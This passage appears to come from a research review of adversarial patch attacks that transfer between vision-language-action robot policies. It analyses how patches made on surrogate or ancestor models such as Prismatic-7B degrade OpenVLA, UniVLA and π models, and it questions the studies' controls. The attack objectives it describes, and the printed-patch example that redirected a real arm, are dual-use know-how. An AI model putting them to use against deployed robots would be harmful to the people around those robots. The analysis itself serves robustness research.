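Similar fine-tuning data also seems to help the attacker. The surrogate for all these patches was the copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the Long suite, so on Long the surrogate and victim had learnt from demonstrations of the same tasks. There, UPA-RFAS left the separately tuned model with 3% success when the patch came from simulated images, and four of the six earlier patches left it with 3% or 4%. On the other three suites, success averaged 57% under UPA-RFAS and 80% or 81% under those four earlier patches. Even a patch fitted to action tokens thus seems able to transfer to a model with a different action head when the fine-tuning data is similar. An attacker would not have this help against a company that fine-tunes on private recordings.

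The patches made from real-world images are a better guide to that situation. UPA-RFAS patches of this kind reduced the separately tuned models' success by 35.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the best earlier patch. On Long, success fell to 27% with UPA-RFAS but stayed at 80% or higher with the earlier patches. Targeting features made the largest relative difference when the attacker lacked images from the victim's own setting.

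The paper reports random-noise results only for OpenVLA, not OpenVLA-OFT, and they match those of Wang and colleagues exactly. Xu and colleagues provide a rough substitute for the missing control. When they put random patches of the same size in both of OpenVLA-OFT's camera views, average failure on LIBERO rose from about 2.8% to 14.3%. If a random patch did the same harm in Lu and colleagues' tests, UPA-RFAS would have lowered the separately tuned models' success rate by about 42 percentage points more than a random patch did when made from simulated images, and by 24 points more when made from real-world images.

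Those estimates could be too low, because the harm from a random patch depends on where it is placed. Wang and colleagues chose positions that hid nothing important, as Lu and colleagues did later, and OpenVLA lost only about 5 points with random noise. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the same model lost about 21 points with random noise, close to the loss Pang and colleagues found with random placement. Subtracting one laboratory's control from another's result is a poor substitute for running both on the same victim model, but obstruction alone is unlikely to explain losses as large as those in the table.

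Lu and colleagues don't specify which inputs the victim policies used. Kim and colleagues' best version of OpenVLA-OFT uses a main camera, a wrist camera and readings of the arm's state, and Lu and colleagues' clean success rates are closer to those of this version than to those of the single-camera one. Lu and colleagues also don't say whether the patch appeared in the wrist camera's view. If it appeared only in the main view, an attack on both cameras might do more damage.

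Xu and colleagues tested their own feature-based patches on OpenVLA-OFT, using its encoder. They made a separate patch for each model and camera, so the result doesn't measure transfer. Average failure reached 64.8%, compared with 56.5% for UPA-RFAS, which had no access to the separately tuned models it attacked. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the transferred patch seems to have kept much of the effect of one made for the victim. UPA-RFAS transferred poorly to π0, which has a different ancestor and lost at most 8.5 points.

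### Which parts of UPA-RFAS matter

Lu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to find out what made the patch transfer. They tested patches made from real-world images on the separately tuned victims, which had a task success rate of 61.50% under the full method. A higher rate means that removing the part weakened the attack.

| Part removed | Average task success |
|---|---|
| None | 61.50% |
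| Counteracting perturbation | 62.25% |
| Attention term | 62.50% |
| Semantic term | 63.50% |
| Total difference in features | 64.00% |
| Contrastive part | 70.75% |
| Whole feature objective | 85.75% |

Without the feature objective, the robot's task success rate returned to 85.75%, which is within the range of the earlier patches and almost equal to the 85.7% under random patches in Xu and colleagues' tests. The patch may therefore have done little more than block part of the robot's view. The contrastive part of the objective accounts for more of the effect than the total difference does, which suggests that the direction in which features move matters more than the distance.

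The evidence for the three additions is much weaker. Removing any one of them changed the average by no more than 2 points, and chance alone can produce differences of several points between averages of 400 attempts each. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between independently optimised patches, so some of the difference could come from the particular patch used.

A further test casts doubt on the semantic term. When Lu and colleagues used only action words for it, the robot's success rate was 71.25%, and with only direction words it was 75.00%. They conclude that the patch needs both kinds of word. But the rate was 63.50% when they removed the term, so either incomplete set was worse for the attacker than no term at all. A poorly chosen set of words can apparently pull the patch away from features that transfer.

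Larger patches reduced the robot's average task success, from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 61.50% at 5%, 39.00% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. On a frame 224 pixels wide, the largest of these is a square about 71 pixels across. The trend was less regular within individual suites. When the patch grew from 7% to 10%, success rose from 28% to 41% on Spatial but fell from 78% to 6% on Object. A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels to optimise, but it also covers more of the scene. The researchers did not test random patches of each size, so the fall can't all be attributed to stronger transfer.

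## Patches made on the public model from which policies descend

The patches described so far all need a published VLA as surrogate. An attacker may have no suitable surrogate if a manufacturer keeps its policy private and the policy has no published relatives. However, most VLAs were built from public vision-language models that anyone can still download. In October 2026 Pang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a robot fail using only the public model from which its policy was built.

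### The ancestor-only attacker

In this threat model, the attacker has the ancestor's weights and a public collection of robot images with instructions. The attacker can get one patch into the camera's view but can't choose where it appears. The attacker has no access to the policy's weights, doesn't know how the policy represents movements, and has no related VLA to develop the attack on.

Researchers had already tried similar attacks outside robotics. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu et al. (2024) used public foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) to attack the systems built on them. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) made faint changes to images that disrupted public vision encoders, then tested the same images on fine-tuned versions. DINOv2 classified only 10.4% of the attacked images correctly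 when they had fine-tuned it with LoRA, but 92.4% when they had retrained all its weights. Two other encoders showed the same pattern. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) also reports that light fine-tuning leaves models more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does.

These precedents are discouraging for an attacker who has only Prismatic-7B, the model OpenVLA was trained from. According to *OpenVLA*, robot training updated all 7 billion parameters over 27 passes through the data. Only the later adaptation to LIBERO used LoRA.

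### How much of the ancestor survives robot training

Pang and colleagues nevertheless expected the weakness to survive fine-tuning. They argue that a VLA inherits two abilities from its ancestor, perception (forming a description of the scene) and grounding (finding the things in the scene that the instruction refers to). Robot datasets are far smaller and narrower than the ancestor's training data, so fine-tuning should mostly redirect the output from words to movements and leave both abilities largely intact. A patch that disrupts them in the ancestor should then disrupt them in the robot policy too.

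Direct comparisons of OpenVLA with Prismatic support this only in part. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) had OpenVLA use a simulated arm to put a carrot on whichever board matched the instruction, such as the one showing a yield sign. The arm could always grasp the carrot, so failures should reflect trouble understanding the boards. Prismatic answered questions about the same scenes. OpenVLA did much worse than Prismatic in every category except colour, with the largest drops for traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather icons.

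Placing a carrot is a different test from answering a question, and a household robot may not need to recognise weather icons. But Kachaev and colleagues also compared the models' internal features for cups, bottles and knives. Prismatic's features formed a separate cluster for each kind of object, while OpenVLA's overlapped heavily.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the change with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs. A score of 1 means that inputs similar to each other in one model are equally similar in the other. OpenVLA largely preserved Prismatic's text representations and mainly reorganised its image representations, which a patch has to exploit. However, Shi and colleagues measured this inside the language backbone, so the embeddings that enter it may have changed less.

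The depth of the layers an attack targets also seems to matter. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that standard robot fine-tuning altered text representations more in deeper layers, with CKA similarity falling to 0.34 near the output. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) finds a similar pattern between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, where the last third of the backbone changed but the early and middle layers stayed intact. An attack on early layers therefore has a better chance of surviving fine-tuning than an attack on the model's output.

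### Scrambling the image

The first of Pang and colleagues' three objectives acts on the 256 embeddings that the projector passes to the backbone. Normally, the embedding of a tile showing a mug's handle would closely match that tile's embedding in the clean image. The attacker optimises the patch so that each tile's embedding matches the clean embeddings of other tiles better than its own. The backbone then receives poor information about what is in the image and where.

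This comparison is only relative, so the ranking would stay the same if every similarity rose or fell by the same amount. A second term therefore directly reduces the similarity between each embedding and its clean version. Both terms count all 256 tiles, but the patch covers only 5% of the image, so it has to corrupt tiles it doesn't touch. It can do this because the vision encoders mix information between tiles.

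### Suppressing the evidence for the named object

The second objective uses a "logit lens". A language model chooses its next word by comparing its final internal state with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. The resulting scores, called logits, are higher for closer matches. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer to show which words the internal state already resembles there.

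*Encoded but Unused* (2026) credits the method to the writer nostalgebraist, who described it in 2020, and applies it to image tiles. Tiles on a plate gave nothing informative in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. Tiles on a bowl already gave "bowl" in the earliest layers.

Pang and colleagues use the lens to decide what to erase. For each image and instruction, they pick out the object, an attribute and a spatial relation. If the instruction were to pick up the black bowl next to the plate, these might be "bowl", "black" and "next to the plate". For each tile, they calculate

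evidence = average match between the tile's internal state and the vectors of those words.

They then optimise the patch to lower this score, giving most weight to the tiles that had the strongest evidence in the clean image.

The instruction only determines which words to look for. Prismatic places the image before the text, and each position can use only earlier ones, so the internal states of the image tiles can't depend on the instruction. The patch therefore removes general evidence of a bowl, not the model's representation of the user's request for one.

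The lens also doesn't reliably show what a model has recognised. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that its output matched object words best at about layer 26 of 33 on average, whereas Pang and colleagues applied it to a layer in the first half of the backbone. In a second model, the lens gave the correct object word for only 6.5% of tiles even at the best layer. *LatentLens* (2026) adds that the lens may return a likely next word, such as "potato" when the tile encodes "couch". Lowering the score for "bowl" therefore doesn't necessarily remove the information a robot uses to find one.

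### Combining the two objectives

The third attack optimises one patch for both objectives. It starts with the visual objective and adds the word objective once the embeddings have moved far enough from their clean versions.

The word objective made the patch more effective only under this full schedule. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, OpenVLA completed 39.0% of tasks with the staged patch and 42.0% with a patch made using the visual objective alone. Success was 42.8% when the researchers kept the delay but didn't wait for the embeddings to move far enough, and 47.0% when they used both objectives from the start.

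The version without the delay also suppressed the word evidence more than the staged version did, but it made the robot fail less often. This counts against the idea that the robot fails because the evidence for the named object is gone. The researchers made these comparisons on OpenVLA itself, which a real attacker with access only to the ancestor model couldn't do, and the paper doesn't state whether they chose the schedule before seeing the results. The visual objective doesn't depend on that choice and accounts for most of the attack's effect.

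### Results on OpenVLA and UniVLA

Pang and colleagues made patches on Prismatic-7B and tested them on OpenVLA and UniVLA, with 500 attempts in each LIBERO suite. They placed the patch at a random position and kept it there for the whole attempt. The table shows average task success over the four suites for patches made from LIBERO images.

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% |
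| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% |
| Word objective | 41.40% | 56.50% |
| Visual objective | 35.50% | 48.05% |
| Both objectives | 33.20% | 45.95% |

The combined patch lowered UniVLA's success rate by about 22 points more than a random patch did, compared with 16 points more for OpenVLA. On both models, the random patch alone caused more than half of the total loss. As a share of the success rate that remained under the random patch, however, the additional loss was the same for both models, at 32%.

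That similarity is striking because the models' robot training differed so much. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Act Anywhere with Task-centric Latent Actions* that UniVLA's robot pretraining took 960 GPU-hours, compared with 21,500 for OpenVLA. If more training steadily removed the inherited weakness, OpenVLA should have been the harder target. But UniVLA may also be more exposed because its action decoder uses both action tokens and visual embeddings to produce movements, so a patch can affect the movements through both.

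The visual objective alone accounts for about 14 of the 16 points on OpenVLA and 20 of the 22 on UniVLA. The paper averages results over five separately optimised patches but does not report how much they varied, so it is hard to judge the 2 points that the word objective adds. Existing attacks adapted to the ancestor had smaller net effects. The encoder attack by Xu and colleagues reached 3 points on OpenVLA and 8 on UniVLA, while UPA-RFAS, the attack by Lu and colleagues, reached 7 and 12 without the parts that require a VLA.

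On OpenVLA, the ancestor patch was much weaker than a good patch made on a sibling, which had a net effect of about 63 points in the re-run of UADA. But on UniVLA, the ancestor patch did more damage than UADA, 22 points versus about 12. The tests differed in other ways, but the ancestor patch targeted features that UniVLA also inherited. Pang and colleagues didn't make a comparable patch on OpenVLA itself, so their results don't show how much of OpenVLA's full vulnerability comes from the ancestor.

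Even without a patch, their OpenVLA policy completed only 68.8% of Object tasks, whereas *OpenVLA* reports 88.4%. Their paper doesn't explain the difference. A policy that already fails more often may be easier to disrupt.

### Which tasks suffer most

OpenVLA's net effect was larger on Spatial than on Long, which Pang and colleagues attributed to the precision that Spatial tasks require. UniVLA's results don't fit this explanation, because its net effect was largest on Long, at 31 points, followed by Spatial at 30, Object at 14 and Goal at 12.

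The two models look more alike when the loss is expressed as a share of the success left by the random patch.

| Suite | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 41% | 41% |
| Object | 29% | 22% |
| Goal | 23% | 15% |
| Long | 39% | 56% |

Long tasks are therefore among the most vulnerable on both models. This may be because many of them have two parts, such as turning on a stove and then putting a pot on it, which gives the patch two chances to cause a failure.

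Pang and colleagues also compared OpenVLA's responses to clean and patched versions of the same Spatial images. The ancestor patch changed the response more than the random patch did at every stage they measured, from the projector to the final movement. But the difference in movement was small. On a scale where 1 means the same movement as with the clean image, the ancestor patch scored 0.48 and the random patch 0.52. By their formula, the ancestor patch pushed the movement only about 12% further from the original. Yet the two patches' success rates on that suite differed by 27 points. Small errors may build up over an attempt, which can last 220 steps, or the direction of the error may matter more than its size.

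### Patches from the wrong ancestor

If the patches exploit something OpenVLA inherited, patches made on less closely related models should do less damage. Pang and colleagues repeated the attack using two other public vision-language models as surrogates. The table gives OpenVLA's average success with the combined patch; with random noise, it was 48.98%.

| Surrogate | Main components shared with OpenVLA | Task success | Net effect |
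|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | Both vision encoders and the language backbone | 33.20% | 15.8 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language backbone | 43.78% | 5.2 points |
| PaliGemma-3B | A SigLIP-based encoder, without DINOv2 | 48.73% | 0.3 points |

Changing the vision encoder while keeping the same language backbone removed two-thirds of the net effect. A shared backbone is therefore not enough for strong transfer, and a shared vision encoder is the most likely source of the lost effect. This fits the finding that the visual objective causes most of the damage.

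LLaVA's remaining 5 points may not come from the backbone. *OpenVLA* notes that Prismatic was trained on LLaVA-1.5's data mixture, so the two models learnt to connect images and language from much of the same material. The effect of LLaVA's patch was also uneven, with a net 11 points on Spatial but no more than 4 on any other suite.

Patches made on PaliGemma did no better than random noise, even though PaliGemma and OpenVLA both use a SigLIP encoder. A patch may have to disrupt OpenVLA's DINOv2 encoder as well, or two encoders from the same family may differ too much after separate training for a patch to transfer.

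The three surrogates can't show whether an attacker needs to match only the victim's encoders or its language backbone too. Testing that would take a model with Prismatic's encoders and a different language backbone, whose patches could be compared with Prismatic's. The surrogates also differ in size, training and image resolution, and Pang and colleagues tested them all against the same victim.

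The weakness may go back further, to Prismatic's vision encoders. Prismatic's makers found that vision-language models usually perform better if the vision encoder stays frozen during training, so Prismatic's encoders may be nearly identical to the published SigLIP and DINOv2. If so, an attacker might not need Prismatic, and policies descended from other models with the same encoders could share the weakness. Attacking an encoder can disable the larger model around it. When Pulfer and colleagues disrupted only the SigLIP features inside PaliGemma, a standard score for its image captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Pang and colleagues didn't test patches made on the encoders alone.

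### An earlier failure with the same model family

The Prismatic family contains several dozen models with different combinations of encoders, backbones and training data, so researchers could run the missing comparison. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested over 40 models, most of them from this family, with images optimised to make a model answer harmful questions. An image optimised on one model almost never worked on another, whether or not the two shared an encoder or a language model.

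They found partial transfer only between nearly identical models, and further training soon weakened it. They optimised an image on a model trained for one pass through its data, and with that image the model scored about 87.5% for harmful and helpful answers. After three passes, the same model scored only about 40% with the image, compared with about 30% without an attack. OpenVLA was trained for 27 passes through an entirely different kind of data, yet patches made on its ancestor still had some effect.

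The contrast most likely arises because a jailbreak image must steer the model towards particular answers, while Pang and colleagues' patch succeeds if the robot fails in any way. Their results show that an attacker who has only the ancestor model can sometimes make a robot fail, but not that the attacker can choose what the robot does instead.

### Patches made from real-world images

An attacker may not have images from the place where the robot works, so Pang and colleagues also made patches from BridgeData V2's recordings of a real arm and tested them on the same simulated LIBERO tasks. The combined patches made from these recordings did about as well as those made from LIBERO images. OpenVLA's success rate was 32.90% with the BridgeData patches and 33.20% with the LIBERO patches, while UniVLA's was 46.85% and 45.95%.

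The word objective worked better with the real-world images. OpenVLA's task success rate fell from 41.4% to 39.2% when the researchers replaced the LIBERO images with an equal number from BridgeData V2, and to 36.9% when they used a larger set. They suggest that the patch learns a more general way to suppress evidence when it has to work across many objects and scenes.

These results also help explain why Lu and colleagues' patches were much weaker when they used real-world images. Lu and colleagues had changed the surrogate at the same time, from a copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO to the original OpenVLA. Pang and colleagues kept the surrogate fixed, and even their adapted version of UPA-RFAS lost less than 2 points with real-world images. Much of the weakness in Lu and colleagues' patches may therefore have come from the change of surrogate.

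The victim had already been trained on some real-world images of this kind, however. Recordings from the Bridge datasets made up 13.3% of OpenVLA's original training mixture, before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO. An attacker would have the same advantage against any policy built on OpenVLA. Images from toy kitchens might be less useful against a policy trained only on private recordings, such as those from a hospital.

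### From the simulator to a real robot

The attacker has to know the ancestor, since making patches on the wrong one reduced the net effect from 16 points to 5 or to almost nothing. Keeping the ancestor secret might give a manufacturer only limited protection if most manufacturers choose from a short list of public models. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised single images that jailbroke all eight models in a group, although the images failed on models outside it. If patches behave similarly, an attacker could make one patch on several likely ancestors without knowing which was correct. Pang and colleagues didn't try this. Knowing the ancestor isn't always enough either, as their patches barely affected π0.5 even when made on PaliGemma, its true ancestor.

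The experiments used a simulated robot, and the researchers pasted the patch onto each finished camera image, so the arm could never pass in front of it. A patch in a random place could also cover the arm or the object it had to pick up, which may explain why random noise did so much harm. When Shi and colleagues replaced the whole robot with background in OpenVLA's camera images, success fell by 69 points on average, compared with 48 points when they replaced the target object. A sticker on a table would cover the arm less often, so both the random patch and the ancestor patch might do less damage.

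Printed patches can work on real robots when the attacker has access to more than the public model. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a patch on the wall made a small SO-101 arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials. The researchers repeatedly updated the patch based on how it changed the robot's path, and corrected for the viewing angle and the printed colours. An attacker with only the public model could also correct for angle and colour, but couldn't see how the robot responded before printing the patch.

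## Patches that the policy mistakes for the robot's arm

UPA-RFAS and the patches made on Prismatic both depend on related policies computing similar visual features. Attacks may also transfer because policies share a task. To move a gripper towards a cup, a policy needs to know where the gripper is, and OpenVLA, which gets no joint readings, can find it only in the camera image. In *VLA-Hijack*, published in May 2026, Fu and colleagues call this visual proprioception, after the sense by which people know where their limbs are. They argue that a patch resembling an arm could mislead any policy that locates its arm by sight.

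Suppose the gripper is to the left of a cup and the patch is to the right. A policy that mistook the patch for its gripper would move the arm left, away from the cup.

### The clue in earlier patches

Wang and colleagues optimised their patches only to cause errors in movement, but some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. They attributed this to the restricted camera views. Fu and colleagues took it as a sign that the attack had found something the policy relies on. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* found the same resemblance inside the model, where a UADA patch produced strongly robot-like features in the part of the image it covered.

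A second clue came from a test that applied patches made from real-world images to simulated tasks. Eight versions of the earlier attacks caused average failure rates of 18% to 21% across 12 policies, while an unoptimised picture of a robot arm caused a rate of 23.45%.

This second clue is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the picture's effect was on OpenVLA, which failed 50% of attempts with the picture and 32% with random noise. On UniVLA, the picture raised the failure rate by only 3 percentage points more than noise did, and on CronusVLA it caused fewer failures than any of the eight optimised patches. When the attacker used simulated images, seven of the eight earlier patches also caused more failures on average than the picture did.

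*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* offers better evidence. Its researchers added a second, realistic robot arm to the camera image, again without optimising anything. Average success on LIBERO fell from 68% to 4% for OpenVLA and from 92% to 45% for π0, which descends from a different model. Some of the loss may come from clutter, since the paper reports no test with another object of the same size. But the result fits Shi and colleagues' earlier finding that erasing the robot from OpenVLA's images did more harm than erasing the target object.

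### How VLA-Hijack replaces the arm

Fu and colleagues thought the earlier patches transferred poorly because the real arm was still visible and competed with the patch for the model's attention. Their attack therefore has two parts, one to weaken the signal from the real arm and one to make the patch register as an arm.

For the first part, the attacker compares the vision encoder's features with and without the patch and optimises the patch to make them less alike. Tiles that receive more attention in the encoder's last layer count for more, on the assumption that they show the arm. The quantity to reduce is

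weighted similarity = sum of (tile's weight × similarity of its patched and clean features) ÷ sum of the weights.

In the second part, the attacker pushes the features of the patch itself towards those of an arm. One target comes from words for a robot and its parts, and the other is the encoder's average features for a real arm in clean images. The attack alternates between the two targets because pursuing both at once pulled the patch in conflicting directions.

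Neither part refers to a movement command, so an attacker can also prepare the patch on UniVLA. As the optimisation continued, the patch kept getting better at disrupting other model families, while the earlier attacks soon stopped improving.

The first part is less specific to the arm than its purpose suggests, because every tile has some weight and the model attends to the target object as well as the arm. It therefore resembles the general attacks on features by Lu and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* found that VLA-Hijack suppressed the arm's features but also changed features across the whole image, whereas UADA's changes stayed mostly around the patch.

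Most of the attack's effect also seems to come from the general disruption. Without this first part, the effect on UniVLA fell almost to the baseline. Removing either the word target or the image target weakened the attack less. At the weakest of four settings for the second part, UniVLA still failed 64% of attempts, compared with 74% at the best setting. Fu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, so they have no result for a patch made with the first part alone.

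They also compared these settings on the same UniVLA models they used as victims, and the best settings gave almost exactly the failure rate in their main results. If they used this comparison to choose the settings, that failure rate somewhat overestimates what an attacker without access to UniVLA would achieve.

### Results by model family

The 12 victims were versions of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, each fine-tuned separately on the four LIBERO suites. Fu and colleagues made one patch using simulated images and the OpenVLA version fine-tuned on the Spatial suite, and another using real-world images from BridgeData V2 and the original OpenVLA. They report average failure rates of 61.64% for the first patch and 63.68% for the second.

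The second patch, made from real-world images, appears slightly better only because its average covers all 12 models, while the first patch's average leaves out the surrogate, OpenVLA's Spatial copy. Over the same 11 victims, the second patch's average failure rate is 60.38%. The table shows failure rates for those 11.

| Victims | No patch | Random noise | Arm picture | VLA-Hijack, simulated images | VLA-Hijack, real-world images |
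|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (3) | 28.73% | 33.53% | 44.67% | 99.87% | 99.67% |
| UniVLA (4) | 5.05% | 6.85% | 10.30% | 73.55% | 73.50% |
| CronusVLA (4) | 8.25% | 9.55% | 10.00% | 21.05% | 17.80% |
| All 11 | 12.67% | 15.11% | 19.56% | 61.64% | 60.38% |

The overall average doesn't describe any of the three families well. The patch from simulated images had a net effect of about 66 points on OpenVLA, 67 on UniVLA and 12 on CronusVLA. UADA, the best earlier patch, had nearly as much effect on OpenVLA but much less on the other two families, so most of the improvement over UADA is on UniVLA.

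Even there, results varied greatly by suite. UniVLA failed every attempt on Object, 88.2% of attempts on Spatial and 80.8% on Long, but only 25.2% on Goal. A patch made on UniVLA's Object copy made the Goal copy fail 78% of the time, so the Goal copy isn't inherently resistant. CronusVLA's failure rate ranged from 12.4% on Object to 28.2% on Spatial.

The attack also worked in the opposite direction. Patches made on the four UniVLA copies caused average failure rates of 87% on OpenVLA, 76% on the other UniVLA copies and 17% on CronusVLA. An attacker with UniVLA would therefore have lost little by attacking OpenVLA instead of another UniVLA model.

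Fu and colleagues think the real-world images worked because the concept of a robot arm is the same in a laboratory and a simulator. The BridgeData V2 images show a WidowX arm, while the simulated victims control a Franka Panda, so the patch didn't need to copy the victim's own arm. The policies may recognise arms in general, or the patch's resemblance to an arm may matter less than its disruption of other features.

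### Shared task or shared ancestor

Fu and colleagues present these results as transfer across architectures. The three families produce movements differently but process images in much the same way. OpenVLA and UniVLA also share an ancestor, Prismatic-7B. A patch that disrupted inherited features could therefore produce the same results on both, even if neither policy mistook it for an arm. None of the 12 victim models comes from a clearly different lineage.

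The first stage of CronusVLA's training followed OpenVLA's recipe, so CronusVLA is at least as closely related to OpenVLA as UniVLA is. If being related were enough for the patch to transfer, it should have worked at least as well on CronusVLA as on UniVLA.

The CronusVLA models that Li and colleagues tested on LIBERO receive no joint readings, so they too have to find the arm in the image. The arm explanation therefore predicts strong transfer to CronusVLA, as the other explanation does, but the patch had a net effect of only 12 points.

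Further training may explain CronusVLA's resistance. After that first stage, Li and colleagues retrained every part of the model, including the vision encoder, on about 148,000 robot recordings. They then fine-tuned the whole model for each LIBERO suite, whereas OpenVLA's makers adapted it with LoRA. Pulfer and colleagues found that retraining all the weights protected vision encoders much better than LoRA did. CronusVLA may therefore have moved further from the features it shared with OpenVLA, in which case its resistance would be compatible with the ancestry explanation.

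CronusVLA's use of past frames may also help. In the later version of their paper, Li and colleagues tested several policies with disturbed camera images. With local disturbances such as partial occlusion, CronusVLA kept 97% of its normal success rate, compared with 28% for π0. It kept 96% when most frames were clean, but only 61% when the disturbance affected every frame. A patch that stays in view also corrupts the past frames, so using them seems unlikely to explain the result on its own.

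The CronusVLA victims may also have had a second camera, mounted on the wrist. A patch visible only to the outside camera would leave the wrist camera's image intact. Without a patch, the victims completed about 92% of tasks. This is between the averages in the two versions of the CronusVLA paper, which are 86.2% with one outside camera and 97.0% with an added wrist camera. *Model Card for CronusVLA-Libero* describes a released Goal-suite checkpoint that uses only the outside camera, but Fu and colleagues may have used different checkpoints.

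### What would separate the two explanations

An experiment in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* comes close to testing the arm explanation. The researchers optimised UADA patches on OpenVLA while penalising changes to the features of the tiles that show the robot. As they strengthened the penalty, the attack weakened until it did about as much harm as random noise. They conclude that disturbing the robot's features contributes substantially to the attack. However, any strong penalty leaves the attacker less freedom, and they report no comparison that penalised changes to an equally large area of background. They also tested the patches on the same model they had used to make them, so the experiment does not show what makes a patch transfer to other models.

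The direction the arm moves would be more informative than the failure rates Fu and colleagues report, which are the same whether the arm heads the wrong way in a predictable direction or wanders. If a policy mistakes the patch for its gripper, moving the patch to the other side of the cup should reverse the direction of the command. There would be no reason to expect that reversal if the patch were only disrupting the policy in a general way.

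Another test would be to run VLA-Hijack on Prismatic itself, which is possible because the attack needs no movement commands. If the resulting patch worked as well on UniVLA as the one made on OpenVLA, the attack would not depend on anything OpenVLA learnt about its arm during robot training. The ancestor patch by Pang and colleagues did far less damage to UniVLA than VLA-Hijack did, but the two attacks differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to OpenVLA's robot training.

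Policies that receive joint positions could further test the arm explanation, since they might be able to locate the arm without seeing it. If the explanation is right, an arm-like patch should harm them less. But many such policies barely use the readings. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for robustness to changes in a robot's hardware, gave several models false readings. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96% of Spatial tasks even with the largest errors in the readings, and π0.5's first movement changed no more than it normally does from one run to the next. Only X-VLA clearly relied on the readings, and its success rate fell by about 20 points.

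Other policies depend heavily on readings of the robot's state. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a policy that, without these readings, completed 44.0% of LIBERO's Goal tasks and only 2.0% of its Long tasks. A version with the readings but no image completed 96.0% of Object tasks. A policy like that could withstand a patch on LIBERO because it can perform familiar movements without images, so researchers would need less predictable scenes to test whether policies mistake patches for the robot's arm.

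How the readings enter the model could also affect the result. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), π0.5 receives them as text in its prompt, while GR00T N1, another VLA, passes them directly to its action head. A patch that corrupts the backbone's features might therefore interfere with how π0.5 uses the readings but not with how GR00T N1 receives them.

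Researchers can already train policies that differ only in whether they receive joint readings. *AimBot* (2025) reports that π0 completed 94.2% of LIBERO tasks when trained with the readings and 92.8% when trained without them. Removing them from an existing policy also had a modest effect in *ReViP* (2026), where success fell from 94.2% to 90.5%. If the same patch did much more damage to the π0 trained without readings, that would support the explanation that the policy mistakes the patch for the arm, because both versions share an ancestor. Equal damage would be hard to interpret, since the version with readings might not be using them. A better test would compare two policies that have the same ancestor and similar success without a patch, but only one of which fails when given false joint readings.

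## Why patches made elsewhere barely affect the π models

Patches made on other models most reliably disabled OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which all descend from Prismatic-7B. They did little harm to Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, which descend from PaliGemma, use a wrist camera as well as a main one, and produce movements by flow matching. Both π models are still vulnerable to a patch made with access to their own weights, which stopped them almost completely.

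### Patches from OpenVLA and PaliGemma

Lu and colleagues tested their UPA-RFAS patches, which disturb OpenVLA's visual features, on a π0 model. Without a patch, the model completed 92% of LIBERO tasks. Its success rate fell to 86% with the patch made from simulated images and to 83.5% with the one made from real-world images. The same attack lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 35.5 to 92.5 percentage points. With earlier patches, π0 completed 88.5% to 93.5% of tasks. The top of that range is higher than π0's score without a patch, which gives an idea of how much these averages vary by chance.

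Lu and colleagues report no test of a random patch on π0. When Xu and colleagues put random patches in both of π0's camera views, its success rate fell by about 5 points. If a random patch did as much harm in the tests by Lu and colleagues, optimising the patch accounts for only about 1 of the 6 points lost with simulated images and 4 of the 8.5 lost with real-world ones. But Lu and colleagues placed their patches where they hid nothing important, so a random patch may have done less harm in their tests.

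The π models are built on PaliGemma, not OpenVLA. Pang and colleagues made patches on PaliGemma, one for each of π0.5's cameras, and tested them on π0.5 in 500 attempts per suite. For comparison, they also tested UADA patches, which were made on OpenVLA and target its movement commands. The table shows π0.5's average task success.

| Patch | Surrogate | LIBERO images | Real-world images |
|---|---|---|---|
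| None | – | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Random noise | – | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Visual objective | PaliGemma | 93.65% | 93.9% |
| Word objective | PaliGemma | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Both objectives | PaliGemma | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| UPA-RFAS, adapted | PaliGemma | 92.85% | 94.1% |
| UADA | OpenVLA | 87.7% | 82.9% |

The PaliGemma patches had a net effect of 0.5 to 2.4 points, compared with 16 for the best Prismatic patch on OpenVLA. The random patch lowered π0.5's success rate by only 2 points, so a better patch could have lowered it much further.

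UADA did more damage than any patch from the true ancestor, with net effects of about 7 and 12 points. If transfer depended only on ancestry, UADA should have done less damage, because OpenVLA and π0.5 have different ancestors. π0.5 also has none of the action bins that UADA targets. With LIBERO images, most of the effect came from the Long suite, where π0.5 completed 71.6% of tasks with the UADA patch and 89.0% with a random one. With real-world images, the Object suite was affected almost as much, with completion rates of 83.2% and 98.2%, respectively.

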